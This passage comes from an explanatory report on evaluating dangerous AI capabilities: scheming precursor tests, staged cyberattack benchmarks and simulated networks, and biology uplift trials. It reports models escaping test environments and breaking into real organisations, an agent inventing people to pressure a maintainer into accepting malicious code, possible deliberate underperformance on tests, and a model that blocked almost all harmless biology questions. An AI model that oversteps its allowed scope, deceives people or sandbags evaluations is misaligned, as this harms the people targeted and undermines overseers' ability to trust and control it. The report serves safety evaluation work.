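Other researchers doubt that prompted behaviour of this kind counts as scheming. Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told Transformer in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that scheming "requires intent" and that the model has to act of its own accord. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests when agents scheme voluntarily and, separately, whether they can scheme when given guidance. Newer results are also hard to interpret. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini 3.1 showed more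 scheming-related reasoning than earlier versions, and a reader asked whether this meant that it was more capable, less well aligned or playing a role.

### Testing scheming directly

Apollo Research presents the back-test as a small piece of evidence, less rigorous than a published paper. Both sets of tests were small and flawed, and other precursor tests might do better. Apollo encourages other evaluators to back-test their own precursor tests. It also recommends trying to test the dangerous ability directly before settling for a precursor test, though it accepts that this isn't always possible.

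A direct test may come too late to give warning, because a model can pass it only once it has the ability. Claude 3 Opus had been available for nine months when Apollo published its scheming tests in December 2024. The precursor tests would not have helped in that case either, since Apollo built them two months after the model's release. But late warning is still a risk in general, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for it by setting alert thresholds somewhat below its critical capability levels, in case a model reaches one of those levels before the next full assessment.

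A direct test with hints might be a reasonable compromise. If a model schemes only when hints point towards it, developers may have some time before it schemes without them. In Apollo's scheming tests, scores were higher on the easy version than on the medium version in 55.3% of cases and lower in 7.9%. Apollo did not measure how long models took to progress from one version to the next, so the amount of warning is unknown.

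Both approaches become less reliable as models improve. A model that can scheme can also fail a precursor test on purpose. Balesni and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes rule this out by showing that the model is too weak to scheme. They add that this argument is circular when the test measures the abilities that deliberate failure requires. Direct tests are less reliable when models realise that they are being tested. In May 2026 Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model it had tested before.

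Apollo has since moved away from trying to separate ability from inclination in its scheming tests, and is focusing more on inclination as models become more capable. Its research list, which runs to July 2026, contains no second back-test of precursors.

### Precursor tests still in use

Google still relies on precursor tests for this kind of risk. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that a model would need both situational awareness and stealth to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use the relevant facts about its own circumstances, and stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth.

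These low scores affected how Google interpreted a more direct finding by outside testers, that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google accepted that this could affect users but considered severe harm very unlikely, because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness. Google also had more direct evidence for this conclusion, since the testers found that the model did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage of AI research.

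Google's tests may share some of the faults that Apollo found. In one awareness test, the model has to notice that its own settings limit the length of its answers and then change those settings, which again depends on one unusual insight. Gemini 3 Pro also scored lower than its predecessor on many of the tests.

In another test, the model received a faulty calculator. In one transcript, it noticed the strange results but leaned towards using the calculator anyway, reasoning that the test might require it. A model that used the calculator would lose the point even though it had noticed the problem. So a precursor score, too, can reflect a model's inclination as well as its ability. Google checked for deliberate underperformance and found none.

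Precursor tests have since become more important in Google's decisions. In April 2026 Google made stealth and situational awareness a formal capability level. A model that reaches this level needs periodic assessments of the risk from misalignment, which can cover its inclinations as well as its abilities. Google treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk, so a capable model that the tests miss could go without those assessments.

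## Cyberattacks divided into stages

Evaluators can test a whole cyberattack without harming anyone by building a private network for a model to attack. They have also spent years testing the separate skills an attack requires. Hacking is therefore one of the few dangerous capabilities with enough results to compare scores on those skills with success at a whole attack.

### The attack chain

Security specialists often describe an intrusion as a chain of stages. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. The table applies them to a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

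| Stage | What the attacker does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | Learns who works in the accounts department |
| Weaponization | Prepares the tools | Obtains a program that locks files |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | Emails the program as a fake invoice |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to run them | An employee opens the invoice on an outdated computer |
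| Installation | Secures lasting access | The program survives a restart |
| Command and control | Directs the tools from outside | The program contacts the criminals for instructions |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for | The program locks the files and shows a ransom demand |

Defenders find the chain useful because they can stop an attack by blocking any stage it depends on. Not every attack depends on all seven stages, though. For example, an attacker can flood a website with traffic until it fails without installing anything on it.

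### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used the chain to look for bottlenecks that AI would remove, meaning stages that require a lot of time, money or skill from attackers. Finding an unknown flaw in software, for example, can take experts months, so only well-funded groups can carry out some attacks.

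The cyber safety-case template assesses whether a model could help someone complete an attack, whereas this framework estimates how much work the model would save an attacker. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of expert work, 80 of them spent looking for a flaw. A model that cuts the search to a tenth of the time reduces the total to 28 days. Cutting a five-day stage by the same proportion would only reduce the total to 95.5 days. A model could therefore make attacks much more common even if it couldn't carry one out alone.

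The researchers at Google DeepMind worked in four steps:

1. They reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack to study, including phishing and ransomware.
2. They estimated which stages of each attack were most costly, using records of past breaches and a survey of experts.
3. They selected 50 unpublished challenges that test the skills those stages require. As in the template's practice attacks, the model has to find a hidden string of characters, the "flag".
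4. They ran a model on the challenges and judged how much it would lower the cost of each stage.

The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy, 4 of the 28 medium and 1 of the 12 hard. The table shows its success rate by skill.

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 40% |
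| Developing malicious software | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting weaknesses | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model would not give attackers any breakthrough abilities. Many of its failures came from small errors in commands or from repeatedly trying slight variations of the same generic approach. They suspect it did best at avoiding detection because those challenges required fewer long sequences of exact commands.

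The model could enter only 30 commands per challenge, so these low scores are weak evidence of what it could have done with more effort. A success rate on puzzles is also hard to convert into the number of days saved, which the framework is meant to estimate.

### Cybench's subtasks

An earlier benchmark allows a more direct comparison of subtasks and whole tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. The fastest human team had taken two minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest. *Cybench* divided each task into subtasks, each with a question and an answer. In one task, the model had to get past a login page. The first subtask was to name the file that contained the account details, the second was to name the file that contained the flaw, and the last was to give the flag.

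Cybench scored eight models in three ways. In the unguided test, a model received only the final goal. In the guided test, it received a series of questions leading to that goal, but only the final answer counted. The subtask score is the share of all these questions it answered correctly.

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
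| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

OpenAI's o1-preview answered nearly half of the questions but completed only a tenth of the tasks. The eight models together solved 31 of 320 tasks without guidance and 35 with it, so knowing the steps did little to help them complete tasks. Zhang and colleagues think the models lacked the insights that take experts a long time to reach. On the hardest task, no model could carry out the attack even when the questions pointed to the right method.

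Guidance helped more when the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three attempts and a better way to control the computer. Its score was then 20% without guidance and 27.5% with it, and the hardest task it solved went from one that had taken people 11 minutes to one that had taken them two hours.

Guidance could also reveal answers. On the login task, GPT-4o named the wrong file when asked where the flaw was, but the next question included the correct file name. GPT-4o went on to find the flag.

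The subtask scores ranked the models in roughly the same order as the unguided scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. But o1-preview came first on subtasks and only tied for third on whole tasks. With one attempt per task, a lead of two or three tasks could easily be luck.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

A Cybench task usually tests one skill on a small target. A real intruder may have to move through many computers and use what they find on one to reach the next. To test this, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

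The table gives results from AISI and from a joint evaluation with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026).

| Model | Released | Average steps | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models by July | – | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

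Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial site that no model had completed before.

The average number of steps a model completes is only a rough guide to how often it achieves a full takeover. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6 but completed the attack once. In a long attack, small improvements at each step can also greatly increase the rate of full takeovers. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate at each from 96.3% to 98.4% would double that rate from 30% to 60%.

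The Last Ones is an easy target with a planted route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from a network with stronger security controls and no planted route. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

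Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But the test favoured the attacker, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

### Did the parts give warning?

Scores on isolated skills rose before whole attacks succeeded, which gave about a year's notice that models were becoming capable of hacking. AISI also has a set of about 95 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a website. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, a year before Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.4, which had not taken over the network, scored 52% on expert-level tasks. Mythos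 Preview scored 69% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, and both had taken it over.

The scores were a poorer guide to when whole attacks would succeed. Like METR, AISI estimates how long a task models can complete, but it uses its narrow cyber tasks and a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models' abilities are in line with long-term trends, but its example is a software engineering test. AISI was still surprised by the speed of progress in December, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

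By spring 2026 the narrow tasks had also become too easy to give further warning. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported the same problem with other benchmarks. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that evaluators were "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

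The security company Irregular tested two of the models that AISI ran on Zero Energy. The table combines AISI's results with those in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
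| Zero Energy (completed runs) | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at two of the three isolated skills, so its successor had little room to improve on them. Yet the successor's success rate on multi-stage scenarios was more than twice as high, and it always took over Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Even results on another complete attack, The Last Ones, were a poor guide to performance on Zero Energy, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones when The Decoder compared the leading models.

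Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model had trouble coordinating an operation, performed worse on tasks that required long, consistent reasoning, and struggled against well-protected targets. Testing one stage at a time can easily miss the first two problems.

Open-weight models show a similar gap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. The narrow scores alone would have led to overestimating both models. AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular skill or couldn't sustain a long operation, and it has only a few simulated networks to compare them on.

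A low score on one stage could also mislead, by making a model seem less capable than it is. CAISI also reports results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in a web browser's code into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage in 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in 20 on average. Yet Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones once. A developer who assumed that a model must be able to reach that final stage to attack a company would have wrongly concluded that Kimi K3 couldn't do so.

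OpenAI slowed Astra's release in response to an early warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the company's concerns about the model on 7 August, almost four months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. The warning came from internal tests of Astra and experts' assessments, not from a forecast based on earlier models' scores.

### Models that entered real systems

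In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had attacked real organisations during tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and broken into three organisations' systems.

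Infosecurity Magazine reported in September that Anthropic had found a fourth case, which its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) describes one break-in, and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes three.

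Earlier tests had indicated that the Claude models had much of the necessary ability. In April, AISI had judged Mythos Preview capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. Mythos 5, a later model involved in the incidents, ranked second on The Last Ones, behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The incidents added evidence about gaining access, which The Last Ones had left out, but they don't show that the models could get into a well-defended system.

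The older results for Google and Meta are much less informative, because both companies had far stronger models by the time of the incidents. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of DeepMind's 50 challenges in early 2025, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 3 of Cybench's 40 tasks in 2024.

A model can break into a system without recognising that the system is real. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A human tester given the same false information might also have attacked the wrong computer. Anthropic nevertheless judged the models' behaviour misaligned in its September assessment, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

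Tests of hacking skill could not have predicted this part of the incidents, because a model that would stop on realising its target was real can score the same in a simulation as one that would carry on. So the incidents confirm that the models had dangerous skills, but the harm came from a combination of those skills, the evaluators' mistake and the models' poor judgement.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate incident. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it.

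AISI is not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional scenario. A faulty prompt led some agents to think they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope, but agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. It would be more worrying if the agent knew the people were real and was willing to deceive them to complete a task than if it mistakenly believed they were fictional.

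### Where stages help

The volunteer in AISI's incident refused the malicious code, so the attack failed at delivery even though the agent had already written the code and chosen a target. AISI discovered the activity because its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Dividing the attack into stages shows that human review of outside code and monitoring of network traffic both worked. AISI warns that in several cases the attack came close to succeeding, and that people's alertness stopped it rather than a reliable technical barrier.

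Difficulty evading detection may still limit the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at only 52% of Irregular's isolated evasion tasks, hardly better than its predecessor. AISI's whole-attack tests have barely measured this ability, because nobody was defending the simulated networks. The stage tests therefore give a reason to doubt that Astra would do as well against a company with an alert security team as it did on those networks. Still, a 52% success rate is not very reassuring, since an attacker can try many companies.

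Defenders also need to check regularly which stages are difficult for models. In DeepMind's tests in early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash was best at avoiding detection and worst at exploiting weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite profile. The two sets of tests are too different for an exact comparison, but a defender who relied on DeepMind's results would have expected exploitation to remain a bottleneck.

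Stage results can also keep evaluators from misreading a failed attack. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI's record of its progress showed that it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The failure therefore revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Rodriguez and colleagues wanted their results to help security teams decide what to protect first and practice against realistic AI-assisted attacks. Models can also help with this work. In a two-week exercise, staff at the AI Security Institute used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of the institute's research platform, and fixed several real problems.

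## Biology knowledge tests and laboratory work

Developers can't safely rehearse a whole biological attack as they can a cyberattack, so they have relied mostly on written tests of biological knowledge. By 2025 models had overtaken experts on several of these tests. But when 153 novices worked in a laboratory that summer, those who could use the latest models were not significantly more likely to complete the main tasks than those who could only search the internet. High scores on the written tests seem to have made models look more useful to novices than they were, whereas low scores on the bAbI tasks had made GPT-3 look weaker than it was.

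### What the written tests measure

LAB-Bench, published in 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday research work, such as reading figures, searching databases and finding mistakes in protocols (the written instructions for experiments). *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now score nearly perfectly or beat people in several of LAB-Bench's sections.

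Some of the questions are easier than the real work. For the protocol section, the test's designers put errors into published protocols and asked models to find them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that an attacker could look up the correct version. Laurent and colleagues built a more realistic successor to LAB-Bench, in which models have to write their own answers and often find the right paper or file. Models scored 26 to 46 points lower on it than on the same kinds of task in LAB-Bench, so the format alone accounted for much of their earlier success.

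The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is harder and more relevant to dangerous capabilities. It has 279 questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments, often with a photograph, and its designers tried to test practical knowledge that is not on the internet. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In 2025 the best model outscored 94% of the virologists.

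The experts' low average partly reflects strict scoring. Each question has several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies all the true ones. An expert who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get 24% of the questions right (0.75⁵). The same rule applies to models, so the comparison is still fair, but an average of 22.1% doesn't mean that virologists are usually wrong about their own experiments.

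Developers still use the VCT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk and cautions that it does not measure the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

### Uplift trials on paper

A model's own score doesn't show how much it would help a person who can already search the internet. Uplift trials measure this by giving a model to some participants, usually chosen at random.

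OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. All the participants wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

| Group | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
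|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect any but very large effects. Experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, but they also had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI hoped that such a test could serve as a tripwire, though it noted that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

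Anthropic's 2025 trial was smaller. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Ho and Berg found the pass mark hard to interpret because people using only the internet scored 25%, and one of Anthropic's danger levels was five times that. A score of 125% is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%.

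By then, models could make a large difference to written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved at a computer, including LAB-Bench and the VCT. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with an expert score. Only ten novices did the written and multiple-choice problems, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to other people.

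### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such gains carried over to physical work. They recruited people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

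The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The five tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

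In the table, the ratio is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's.

| Task | Internet | AI and internet | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
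| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks this way without correcting for it, and four independent tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one result with P < 0.05 by luck. Across all participants, the AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average.

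Hong and colleagues then combined the five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably gave a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with none.

The AI group got further through the work even when they didn't finish it. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. Someone who judged the models by these steps would have expected more people in the AI group to complete the core tasks, but one fewer did than in the other group.

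Progress on separate tasks did not lead to more people completing all three, partly because the same people tended to succeed at several of them. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group would have completed all three tasks. The actual rate was three times as high in the internet group and nearly twice as high in the AI group. Multiplying success rates gave too low an estimate, as it did for the self-replication milestones.

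Participants could also succeed without reaching one of the trial's milestones. In the AI group, 14 people produced enough virus to pass, but only 10 reached the intermediate milestone for that task, so at least four passed without it. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark after the trial, before they knew which group was which, and this may explain the mismatch.

### What the trial could have missed

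Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters expected lower rates, 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The work proved much harder than any of them had expected, and so few participants succeeded that the trial could miss quite large effects.

If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial is therefore good evidence against the jump its designers expected but weak evidence against a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

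### Why the models helped less than their scores suggested

Physical skill is the most obvious thing missing from a written test. A novice has to learn to keep samples uncontaminated and to recognise healthy cells by sight. Video can show movements that are hard to describe, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But the results only partly fit this explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, but over half of the internet group managed it. It was also the task with the clearest sign of a benefit from AI. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, which required choosing the right fragments and materials from written information, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but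 they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as the others. So some of the shortfall came from mistakes in the kind of work that written tests are supposed to cover.

How novices used the models may also explain part of the gap. Virologists wrote the VCT's questions, which use the right technical terms and include the relevant details. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but that comparison was too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

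Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so their participants were not getting the best out of the models either. Those participants still gained far more than the novices in the laboratory, who used models of the same generation, which means poor use of the models can't easily account for the whole difference. The written problems were fully described and a participant could pass them to a model, whereas participants in the laboratory had to work out what the problem was.

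The trial also provides little evidence about current models or about people with training. GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks, and developers have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because later models, better tools and more practised users could all increase the benefit. They also cite studies in which AI systems sped up the work of experienced researchers, who can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a better question.

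The participants' work was easier than an attacker's would be, because they did not have to set up the laboratory, acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project. This makes the low completion rate more striking, but it also means the trial could not measure any help models might give with those steps.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words and usually learn by doing. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, argued that a lack of tacit knowledge, materials and equipment would hinder most groups that tried to use AI for biotechnology. If so, most groups would still face these barriers even if they used a model that scored perfectly on a written test.

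Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject this view and argue that it gives a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. They also asked three 2024 models for help recovering a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, models can already describe in words what a motivated person needs to succeed.

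However, accurate guidance is only a written result. The bomb-maker's case shows that one determined person could learn difficult chemistry, but it doesn't show how many people would fail or whether growing and handling viruses is similar. The laboratory trial gives each side some support. Many novices learned to grow cells without a mentor, which suggests that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than some experts thought. But more than nine in ten failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory provided, though a determined attacker might persist for much longer.

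Ho and Berg take a position in between. They accept that text-based tests miss physical skill, but observe that expert virologists do not consider a lack of it much more important than other obstacles, such as getting access to a laboratory. A suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, though quite a lot of people already have access to one.

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They consider a low score reassuring but a high one ambiguous. Developers also kept many details secret, sometimes to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders could not tell what some tests measured. Four of the eight had published no biology tests.

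SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence but argues that written tests are still useful, though weaker, evidence. Written tests are quick enough to run on every new model, whereas Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory work and published their results six months later.

### How developers decided

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop biological weapons. It called the change a precaution and did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, despite their doubts about the tests.

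Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial that began a month later. The result is only weak evidence that the precaution was unnecessary, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate and measured only part of what an attacker would need to do.

OpenAI made a similar choice with ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that the company classified it as having high capability in biology, which meant OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices.

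In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. As with Opus 4, this commits Anthropic to safeguards but does not require proof that a novice could succeed.

A trial with novices is little help in judging whether a model has crossed the higher threshold, for new weapons, because that threshold concerns well-funded teams. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it but called that "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion about the threshold, with some uncertainty.

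*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, pointed out that the decision depended heavily on tests that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for this threshold dated from May.

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

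### When a false alarm is worth accepting

A developer doesn't need to think a model is probably dangerous to justify safeguards. Let p be the probability that the model would give attackers serious help, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it did, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if

p × H > C, or p > C / H

If safeguards would prevent harm 100 times as great as their cost, they would be worthwhile whenever the probability that an alarm is real was above 1%, even though up to 99 in 100 such alarms might be false. A biological attack could kill a very large number of people, so the ratio could be much higher than 100. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* similarly says that it would not be acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards are sufficient.

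Broad safeguards can still have considerable drawbacks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so students and medical researchers lost help with harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

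Developers can also keep more of an ability's benefits by restricting access to it instead of removing it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

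The case for accepting false alarms depends on the safeguards working. If an attacker can get around the filters, or get the same help from another company's model, the safeguards prevent less harm, so H is smaller and the probability needed to justify them is higher. The safeguards still hinder legitimate researchers in either case.

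## Predicting from broad capability measures instead

The tests described so far all measure performance on a harmful activity or some part of it. An alternative is to measure a model's general capability and predict the specific ability from that. This takes little extra work because general capability scores are soon available for most new models, and nobody has to build a simulated network or recruit novices for a laboratory study.

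### One factor behind many scores

The approach works only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. The table gives invented scores for four models.

| Model | Maths | Coding | General knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 27 | 37 | 30 |
| B | 24 | 49 | 47 | 40 |
| C | 43 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
| D | 47 | 63 | 70 | 60 |
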